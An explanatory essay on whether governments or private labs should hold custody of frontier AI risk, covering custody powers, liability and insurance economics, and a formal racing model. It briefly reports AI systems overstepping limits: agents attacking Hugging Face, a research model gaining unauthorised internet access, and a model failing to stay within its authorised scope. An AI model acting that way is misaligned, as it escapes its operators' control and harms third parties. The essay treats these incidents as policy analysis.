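# Governments versus private developers as custodians of frontier AI risk

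## What holding frontier AI risk involves, and who holds it now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their successors in training. A few companies, known as labs, build nearly all of them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many researchers and some lab leaders believe these systems could cause a catastrophe. If they are right, someone has to decide whether to build the systems, who may use them and when to switch them off. People disagree about whether companies or governments should make those decisions.

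Governments and private developers currently share custody of frontier AI risk. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes two kinds of power. A few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States keep their power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves. Neither kind of power converts easily into the other, since a government can close a lab without being able to do what the lab does.

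Both kinds of power act on weights and compute. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can often retrain away the developer's safeguards. The owner may never notice the theft, because the original stays in place. Compute is the stock of specialised chips, and the data centres around them, on which labs train and run models. It is bulky and expensive and uses a lot of electricity, so a government can find it and deny it to someone much more easily than it can weights.

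### Three dangers

The most familiar danger is misuse, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines as people intentionally deploying AI to cause harm, for instance to write malware or design a biological weapon. Misuse can happen even when the system works exactly as its makers intended. The paper lists states and corporations as possible misusers, along with individuals. This complicates the choice of custodian, because states and corporations are also the two candidates for looking after the technology.

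Loss of control, by contrast, happens when AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. The closest category in Grey and Segerie is misalignment, where a system pursues goals other than the ones people meant to give it. An engineer may still notice a misaligned system and shut it down, so misalignment becomes loss of control only if the off switch or the people responsible for it fail.

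Power concentration occurs when a small group gains control that others can no longer check or reverse. Grey and Segerie class it as a systemic risk, one that arises from AI's role in the economy and politics and can occur without any single system misbehaving. A large market share counts as power concentration only if customers, courts and voters can no longer undo it.

Grey and Segerie call harms "catastrophic" if they reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible, and "existential" if humanity never recovers its potential. The one-tenth threshold is a convention, and much of the policy argument concerns smaller events, such as an attack on a country's power grid.

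Who should be in charge depends on which of these dangers is being addressed and what they would be in charge of. Limiting the weights to few copies and few holders helps against misuse by outsiders but increases the risk of concentrated power. For loss of control, the number of holders may matter less than whether anyone outside the development team can see what is going on and has the authority to halt it.

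### Six powers

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly objects that the word "nationalization" conflates holding a system, having the authority to release it, controlling access to it and having the final say over its use. Custody can be divided slightly more finely into six powers: to train a system, hold its weights, release it, set its permitted uses, inspect it and stop it. A custodian is anyone who holds at least one of these powers.

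People confuse inspection and stop authority more often than any other pair of powers. Stop authority is the power to halt training or use. Without it, an inspector who finds something alarming can only warn. An official who has stop authority but no right to inspect can act only on what others choose to disclose. Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. It differs from stop authority mostly in timing, which matters a good deal if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

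The table shows who held each power in late 2026. Its China column follows The Cairo Review, and its European column follows the text of the EU's AI Act of 2024. The American column covers only federal powers.

| Power | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Labs; no federal licence | Labs, with state influence through planning and compute allocation | Labs; they must notify the European Commission of models above a compute threshold |
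| Hold the weights | Labs, often on cloud companies' machines | Labs; some publish their weights | Labs, most of them based outside the EU |
| Release | Labs, with voluntary government access beforehand; the executive has forced a withdrawal | Labs, subject to state filing and registration | Labs; no prior approval, but legal duties to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Set permitted uses | Labs, by contract and usage policy; the military contests this for its own work | The state sets limits and priorities; labs choose within them | Labs, within statutory bans; the Act exempts military and national-security uses |
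| Inspect | Federal evaluators, by voluntary agreement | The state, through security reviews and required evaluations | The Commission, by law |
| Stop | Labs; the executive, by export controls | Labs; the state, by administrative instruction | Labs; the Commission can require withdrawal from the EU market |

The American entries under "inspect" and "stop" are the least settled. Inspection depends on the developers' consent. *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* (The Decoder) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to pre-release testing by what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same. An executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a voluntary channel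 for early access and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how voluntary the channel is. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had finalized the testing framework in August without publishing it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly now believe that officials expect early access and consultation before any major launch.

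The US government has already stopped frontier models from running. It caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War (called the Department of Defense until 2025), told The Information that he would use export controls and other executive tools against labs that don't cooperate (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

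The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no statute written for the purpose governs the executive's power to stop a model, that the executive need not meet a threshold or publish its reasons, and that a company cannot appeal. One would expect this objection from a libertarian institute. The claim about appeals probably goes too far, since a company could still bring a constitutional case. But it would have no published criteria to argue from, and Cato seems right on that narrower point. The federal government has shown that it can stop a model, but it has no general right to examine models beforehand.

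Reporting duties may come next. Jay Clayton, who heads a presidential task force on AI, said in October that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its charter has it consider whether labs should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has 120 days from early October to report, so its report is due in early February 2027.

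The row on weights lists only who is supposed to have them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American labs and so has fuller access to frontier models than the US government does, though he gives no example. A lab that cannot keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service is a weak custodian, and so is a government that takes them over and guards them no better.

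In China, formal ownership is an even poorer guide to who decides. The Cairo Review describes Beijing's approach as "state steering" rather than nationalization. Beijing can already influence labs through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, procurement, partnerships with state-owned firms and the allocation of compute, so it has little need to seize them. Nationalization could also cause a lab to fall behind, however much state compute it had, if its best researchers left and it began to answer mainly to bureaucrats. The argument is plausible, but it draws heavily on plans and official slogans, which are better evidence of what Beijing wants than of how often it overrules a lab.

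The European Union is nearly the reverse case, with explicit powers over companies that are mostly based elsewhere. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a general-purpose model and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. On the Act's timetable, it has also been able to fine those providers since August 2026. The EU controls access to the European market but can't halt a training run in Texas.

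### From self-regulation to nationalization

Under self-regulation, a lab keeps all six powers. It can make public commitments, as six technology companies did in a White House accord, but it can also change or withdraw them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the accord's latest target dates.

When the law shifts part of custody from developers to governments, inspection usually moves first. A 2025 California law, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Even stronger powers, such as the European Commission's power to recall a model, can leave training and weights with the company. In the US, a binding federal law faces a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin counted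 at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need as many as 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The next step is soft nationalization, in which the state gains control over privately owned labs through reporting duties, contracts, access rights or pressure. The line between this and ordinary regulation is unclear. Decisions about what to release, which uses to permit and when to stop begin to shift to the state, sometimes without any new law.

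Equity stakes may be a smaller step than they sound, depending on the rights attached to the shares. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions two proposals. Publicly held non-voting shares would give citizens part of the profits but transfer none of the six powers. A golden share, which carries a veto when public safety is at risk, would transfer some of the release and stop authority even if it paid no dividend.

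Under hard nationalization, the state takes ownership of the lab or its assets and can claim all six powers together. Ackerman (2026) advocates this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Someone would still have to run the training, quite possibly the same engineers as before.

Chesterman lists the favourite models for an international AI body. One patterned on the International Atomic Energy Agency would mainly inspect. One like CERN, the European physics laboratory, could train systems and hold their weights. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research, so a body modelled on it would hold none of the six powers. Chesterman says that when the United Nations discussed the subject at a summit in 2024, there was neither the will nor the money for anything ambitious.

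### Why ownership and control come apart

A lab's owner controls only the decisions that law, contracts and official pressure leave to it. A government can therefore take over the decisions it cares about one at a time, without taking ownership. This is the central idea of the soft nationalization thesis, which predicts that states will gain control over frontier AI by accumulating such powers and will take outright ownership late, if ever.

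The Cairo Review gives a version of the thesis for the United States in three stages. The first is visibility, in which the state gains powers of inspection through reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large compute clusters. The second is conditional permission. Officials gain access to training runs, hold back certain deployments, restrict the release of weights and have a say over risky biological or cyber capabilities, which moves much of the authority over release and use to the state. The third is operational integration, in which labs run classified development streams, depend on defence contracts, work in secure facilities and let the government direct some of their capacity. The state then influences what a lab trains and where the weights are kept, while private investors still own the company. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these arrangements disappoint the government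 or a crisis intervenes.

The first stage has a precedent. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to require reports from developers of the most powerful models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers had to disclose safety-test results, large compute clusters, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. The government gained a right to this information but took no ownership of the labs, which still decided what to build and release.

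The government lost that right in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Its replacement, in June 2026, was voluntary. The Cairo Review holds that the 2023 duties "normalized a crucial principle", and perhaps they did, but a president can abolish a power that a predecessor created by order. The stages have also come out of order. The government forced models offline, which belongs to the second stage at the earliest, while the first stage still had no general basis in federal law. By then, intelligence agencies were reportedly using frontier models in their own operations, which looks like the third stage. The stages therefore seem better understood as kinds of control that a state can gain in any order and can also lose.

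There are legal and practical reasons to think a government would stop short of owning the labs. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional limits, and the labs are entangled with cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products that no ministry wants to run. An article in the Cairo Review expects something like the American defence industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in an emergency. The counterargument is that these are peacetime obstacles, and that a government would find the money and the legal theory if it believed superintelligent AI was close and private control of it threatened the state. The two sides differ less about law than about how frightened officials will become and how fast. The article acknowledges that some shocks might change the calculation, including a model that crosses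 a recognised danger threshold, a training run that officials learn of too late, and a Chinese breakthrough.

Cloud companies own much of the compute on which labs train and run their models, so they can refuse service or alert officials without owning the lab or being part of government. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials before the June withdrawal. The Cairo Review concludes that labs, cloud providers and governments may come to share control over release.

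Control can shift from developers to government without responsibility shifting too. MeriTalk reports that Clayton has told developers whose AI products hack websites that "you are responsible". That rule is reasonable when a company makes its own decisions, but it is harder to apply once officials have helped choose who gets early access to a model, or ordered it off the market and then allowed it back.

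## Market failure and government failure

Clayton has told developers that they are responsible for what their systems do, but such statements change developers' behaviour only if they expect to pay for the harm. Economists use theories of market failure and government failure to explain what happens when they don't. A market failure occurs when self-interested private choices leave society worse off than an attainable alternative would, and a government failure occurs when public action does so. Wolf (1978), in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*, traces both to the same cause, a gap between the cost of a choice to the person who makes it and its cost to everyone.

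### Why a lab may spend too little on safety

Economists call harm to third parties an externality. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer although they never dealt with the lab. Customers, by contrast, can leave when a product fails them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore finds that market forces back up the law fairly well for small risks and faulty products, but much less well for catastrophes that hit third parties. The incentive to invest in safety weakens further when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

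Safety knowledge has a different problem because it is close to a public good. Every lab can use a published method for detecting a dangerous model, and one lab's use leaves no less for the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project costs $50m and is worth $20m to each of five labs. Together they would gain $100m, but no lab would pay for it alone. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes robustness to shocks in the same way, with benefits spread over many people and costs concentrated on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity.

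Competition can increase or reduce investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several competing companies that build products on it. The supplier may underinvest in safety because it doesn't capture the full gain. The product companies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because they are competing for customers. The analysis concerns toxicity, misinformation and malicious use. Customers can see some of these problems for themselves, but they would have much more trouble telling whether a model could escape its operators' control.

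The third market failure is hidden information. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers of good cars lose out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this argument, which the economist George Akerlof made in 1970, to companies whose care over data can't be observed from outside. An audit helps because it is hard to fake. But the paper argues that disclosure alone is not enough where large harms fall on outsiders, and that liability has to supply the missing incentive. With frontier AI, the lab itself may lack some of the information.

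These theories predict too little spending on safety but don't estimate the shortfall. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of Bengio's review, acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. Labs do publish safety research and adopt common precautions voluntarily, so they spend at least something on safety.

### The judgment-proof problem

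Liability can remedy harm to outsiders by making the company pay, but *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why it breaks down for very large harms. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as costing $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. Likewise, an electric utility with $100m in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and then spend too little on running it safely.

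In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes a loss *L*. Society does best when the company minimises *x + p(x)·L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, a risk-neutral company with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)·y* instead. It therefore spends too little on care, and nothing if its assets are small enough.

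A lab could be among the world's most valuable companies and still be judgment-proof against a disaster costing trillions. Much of its value would probably disappear in the same disaster, so victims could collect less than the lab was worth beforehand. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that governments tend to rescue organisations whose failure would threaten the economy or national security. If the owners of a large lab expect such a rescue, they have less to lose than the full value of its assets.

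### How governments fail

Regulators may come to serve the industry they oversee, which is known as regulatory capture. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". In his account, American oil companies wanted import quotas rather than cash from the government because refiners would have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, whereas a rule that restricts supply keeps the gains for existing firms.

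Some of Stigler's best evidence comes from truck weight limits. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where longer rail hauls left railways less exposed to competition from trucks, and where roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But good roads are a legitimate reason to allow heavier trucks, so the evidence is only partly about special interests.

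A later essay in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims", and a milder version of his theory seems easier to defend. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that rules can protect the public and still favour big companies. For example, American drug companies must prove that their medicines are safe and effective, which large established firms can afford much more easily than small ones.

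A licence to train frontier models could protect existing labs by keeping newcomers out. But that is less clearly bad when each newcomer is another possible source of catastrophe. It would be worse if the regulator accepted the labs' own account of what is safe without checking it.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a more general account of self-interest in government in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They assumed that people pursue their own interests in politics much as they do in markets, an approach now called public choice theory. On this view, officials with no close ties to an industry can still make bad decisions simply because they want bigger budgets or safer careers.

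Wolf calls a public agency's private goals "internalities". They develop because the agency usually can't be judged by its profits or by whether customers go elsewhere. The US postal service once based postmasters' pay partly on how many employees and trucks they had. In fiscal year 1972, the head of the US Navy told commanders to avoid underspending because it might reduce the next year's budget. An AI safety agency would be especially hard to judge, because it succeeds when a disaster doesn't happen. Wolf describes a similar problem for armed forces. The better they deter war, the less seriously people take the risk of war, which weakens the pressure on the forces to perform well.

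Companies have internalities too. Dollery (1994), in *Perspectives on Wolf's Theory of Nonmarket Failure*, reports the economist Julian Le Grand's objection that large private hierarchies also develop goals of their own and that an organisation's environment matters more than its ownership. This seems right. Some managers and researchers at a lab may care more about reaching a technical milestone than about profit, let alone public safety.

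In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, so a central planner can't collect it, whereas prices let people act on it without anyone knowing all of it. His argument would apply even if every official were selfless. A regulator will usually know less than a lab's engineers about what is happening in a training run. But the argument is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary goods, because people can't learn from market prices about a disaster that has never happened. Governments also have some of the relevant knowledge, such as what foreign intelligence services are trying to steal.

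Elections shorten officials' time horizons. Wolf holds that politicians discount the future more heavily than society does and often gain more from announcing a solution than from making it work. A forum post, *Why Governments Can't Be Trusted to Protect the Long Run*, compares a politician nearing a term limit with a farmer nearing retirement. The farmer looks after the soil because he can sell a fertile farm for more, but the politician has no such asset to sell. The comparison works only for value that an owner can sell. The farm's price doesn't include the neighbours' safety, and a lab's share price can't fall below zero however many people a disaster kills.

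Governments are also partly immune from lawsuits. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government for many negligent acts but exempts decisions that involve policy discretion. A decision to train or deploy a dangerous system might well fall under that exemption. When a government does pay damages, the money comes from taxpayers, and the officials who took the risk may lose no more than their jobs.

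### One inequality for both custodians

A simple inequality covers both kinds of custodian. Suppose a decider would gain *B* from going ahead with a system, the chance of disaster is *p*, and the disaster would do harm *H*. The decider expects to bear only a share *k* of that harm, where *k* = 1 would mean all of it. It goes ahead when

**B > p · k · H**

All the numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose the decider gains $2bn from going ahead (*B*), the chance of harm is 1% (*p*), the harm would total $1,000bn (*H*), and the decider would bear a tenth of it (*k* = 0.1). The decider's expected harm is $1bn, which is less than its gain, so it goes ahead. The expected harm to society as a whole is $10bn, so going ahead is a mistake unless other people gain more than $8bn from the system. The decider would stop if *k* rose above 0.2.

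For a firm, *k* comes from limited assets. If the cost of care is left out, Shavell's model makes *k* equal to assets divided by harm, so a firm with $100bn in assets facing a $1,000bn disaster has a *k* of 0.1. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the firm expects to lose $1bn whether the harm is $1,000bn or $10,000bn. Once the harm exceeds its assets, the prospect of a worse disaster gives the firm no further financial reason to be careful.

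A secret state programme has a low *k* because it is unlikely to be exposed. A government might be able to pay for all the damage, but if there is only one chance in ten that anyone will trace the disaster to its programme, *k* is again 0.1. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate injurers who can't pay from injurers who aren't caught, whom earlier writers had tended to lump together. The two need different remedies, since giving a secret programme more money does not raise its *k*. Immunity lowers *k* further. A government with a 50% chance of exposure that would then bear a fifth of the harm also has a *k* of 0.1.

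The inequality leaves out the lab head's own interest in survival. He or she would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, which is a strong reason for caution even though it doesn't appear in the company's accounts. The decider may also be wrong about *p*. A founder who puts the risk at 0.1% rather than 1% would go ahead even with *k* equal to 1, because the expected harm would seem to be only $1bn. Trout lists overconfidence among the distortions in the AI industry. Fear of losing to a rival can have a similar effect by making *B* seem larger.

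Officials who approve other people's systems can be too cautious. Suppose a system would bring society $20bn in benefits and $5bn in expected harm, a net gain of $15bn. An official who bears all the blame for accidents but gets credit for only 20% of the benefits will compare $4bn with $5bn and block it. The official would approve it only if that share rose above 25%. Medicine regulators face much the same problem, since the people a delayed drug would have saved are usually harder to identify than the victims of an unsafe one.

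A government's regulator could block useful private systems while its secret programme took risks that the government would never allow a company to take.

### Comparing real institutions

The failure of either markets or governments doesn't show that the other would do better. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised the "nirvana" approach, his name for comparing an existing institution with an ideal one and concluding that the existing one must be replaced. He preferred to compare real alternatives. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his list of the approach's common fallacies: believing that the grass is greener elsewhere, that improvements cost nothing, and that people could be different.

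Both sides of the custody debate are open to this criticism. Someone who compares today's labs with a national project run by wise and selfless officials assumes that people could be different, as does someone who compares today's regulators with a market in which labs always tell the truth about their models. Cole (2013) argues in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Demsetz's own paper on property rights, published two years before his critique of the nirvana approach, is a perfect example of that approach.

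In 1978, Wolf concluded that whether market or government failure is greater is "in general, indeterminate". By *Market and Non-Market Failures* (1987), he thought that markets are generally more efficient, but that real systems always combine markets and governments, and each can improve the other. His conclusion about efficiency is of limited use for catastrophic risk, because an institution can be good at producing things cheaply and bad at avoiding a rare disaster. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* may offer a more useful test. It holds that an institution's performance depends less on whether it is a regulator, a court or a private arrangement than on features such as whether it is centralised and whether others can contest its decisions.

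### What liability, insurance and audits do to k

Strict liability can raise a firm's *k* only as far as its assets allow, and a statutory cap on damages, such as those for nuclear operators, can lower it. A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. In the earlier example of the firm with $100bn, a $0.8bn precaution that halved the chance of disaster would save society $5bn in expected harm. Under strict liability, the precaution would cut the firm's expected bill only from $1bn to $0.5bn, so the firm would skip it. Under a negligence rule, the precaution would cut the bill from $1bn to nothing, so the firm would pay for it.

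These numbers are also invented, but the logic is Shavell's. The negligence rule has two drawbacks. Once the firm has taken proper care, it pays for none of the remaining $5bn of expected harm, so it still goes ahead. A court also has to decide what counts as proper care, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

Compulsory insurance could in principle raise *k* to 1. A fair premium for a 1% chance of $1,000bn in damage would be $10bn, so a firm that stood to gain $2bn would not go ahead. The firm would be unlikely to buy this insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example of the person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the person would never have borne.

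Insurance can also make things worse, because a fully insured firm has no financial reason to be careful if insurers can't observe its care. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell again found that compulsory cover tends to improve firms' incentives to take care when insurers can observe it and to weaken them when they can't. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets avoids that difficulty, but it excludes smaller firms that could have paid for the risk they expected to create. In frontier AI, it would tend to exclude all but the richest labs.

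Trout thinks insurance could make frontier labs safer, but only if governments design the market carefully. Trout proposes mandatory insurance for catastrophic risks only, provided by one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. The proposal would bar pure captives, which insure only their parent company. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article. Probably no insurer could pay out $1,000bn, so *k* would remain below 1 for the worst disasters. Even so, premiums would put a price on some of the risk, and a lab that disputed its premium would have a reason to show the insurer its evidence.

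Audits add nothing to a firm's assets, but they help insurers link premiums to care and courts tell whether a firm was negligent. They may matter even more for a state programme, because immunity weakens liability and a government that insures itself still pays for losses with taxpayers' money. Exposure is then the main thing that raises *k*. Shavell's last remedy for parties who can't pay is criminal punishment, which could also reach individual officials. But an auditor who reports only to the head of a secret programme does little to make exposure more likely.

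## Why competing labs take risks they would rather avoid

A lab that expected to bear the full cost of a disaster might still risk one if it thought a rival was about to take the same risk. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow only its own work. If only one lab stops, it may lose its place at the frontier, and another lab builds much the same system, so the world is no safer. Each lab therefore moves faster than its leaders think wise. Liability and insurance change what a lab pays for its own disasters, but they don't solve this problem because they don't change what it loses by coming second.

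In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a pause, which they said the world lacks, but they didn't ask for a pause itself.

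### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

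The maximum *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins, but when it is small, a slight cut in safety can decide the race.

The model's last parameter is enmity, *e*. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and *1 − e* if a rival succeeds. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. No team can push the harm onto outsiders, because a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

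Suppose no team knows how capable any of them is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A small cut in safety has two effects on a team. It raises the team's chance of winning, by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s·e*. It also makes disaster more likely in the *1/n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

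**s = µ / (e·n)**

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose total safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both chose total safety, there would be no disasters, and each would win half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to about 60% and its expected payoff to 0.54, even with a 10% chance of disaster if it won. The other team's payoff would fall to about 0.4, so it would want to cut too. They reach equilibrium when both set safety at 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all races end in disaster, so each has an expected payoff of only 0.25, half what it would get if both could commit to total safety.

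The safety level each team chooses depends on what it knows about the other teams' capability. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s = x / (en − e + 1)*, so weaker teams choose less safety than stronger ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses *s = Δ/e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake it.

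The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from these formulas when *µ* = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and success depends heavily on skill. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. Lower enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous and may make it safer.

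Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risks.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model covers a single race with one winner and at most one disaster, in which teams can't negotiate or retaliate. Real labs release new models every few months and watch one another closely, so a lab that takes extra care this year can see whether others do the same. The model also leaves out any commercial reward for being careful. It shows only that teams can make a disaster likely even when they all fear it and would all suffer from it.

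### Pressure from investors and suppliers

Large financial commitments make coming second worse for a lab. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517bn in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, and a delay to a company's next model can reduce its income without reducing what it owes for data centres. In the model's terms, such commitments increase *e*, because a company that loses customers to a rival must still make these payments.

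Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81bn, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Even spending all of that on compute would cover less than a sixth of the $517bn. The rest would have to come from customers, lenders or further investors, all of whom will want competitive models.

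Rosenbacke and colleagues' conclusion that capital "will not let the companies slow down" seems too strong. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have moved the price, and a single day is poor evidence of what shareholders will tolerate over a year. But investors didn't visibly punish the delay, and some may see an accident as a bigger threat to their money than a late product.

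### What the labs did in 2026

Anthropic's rules became more like the racing model in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the case in which every team knows all the capabilities and the leader's safety level is *Δ/e*, so the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks and none when it has no lead.

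In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. A company can safely make such a promise if it doesn't expect anyone to meet the conditions. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

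But some labs paused some work on their own that summer and autumn. In August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, along with external cybersecurity evaluations.

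OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, its second such stop, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, following a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a nearly finished product probably costs a lab more than a fortnight's pause, because the lab has already paid for most of the training.

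On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

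Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a plan with three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work.

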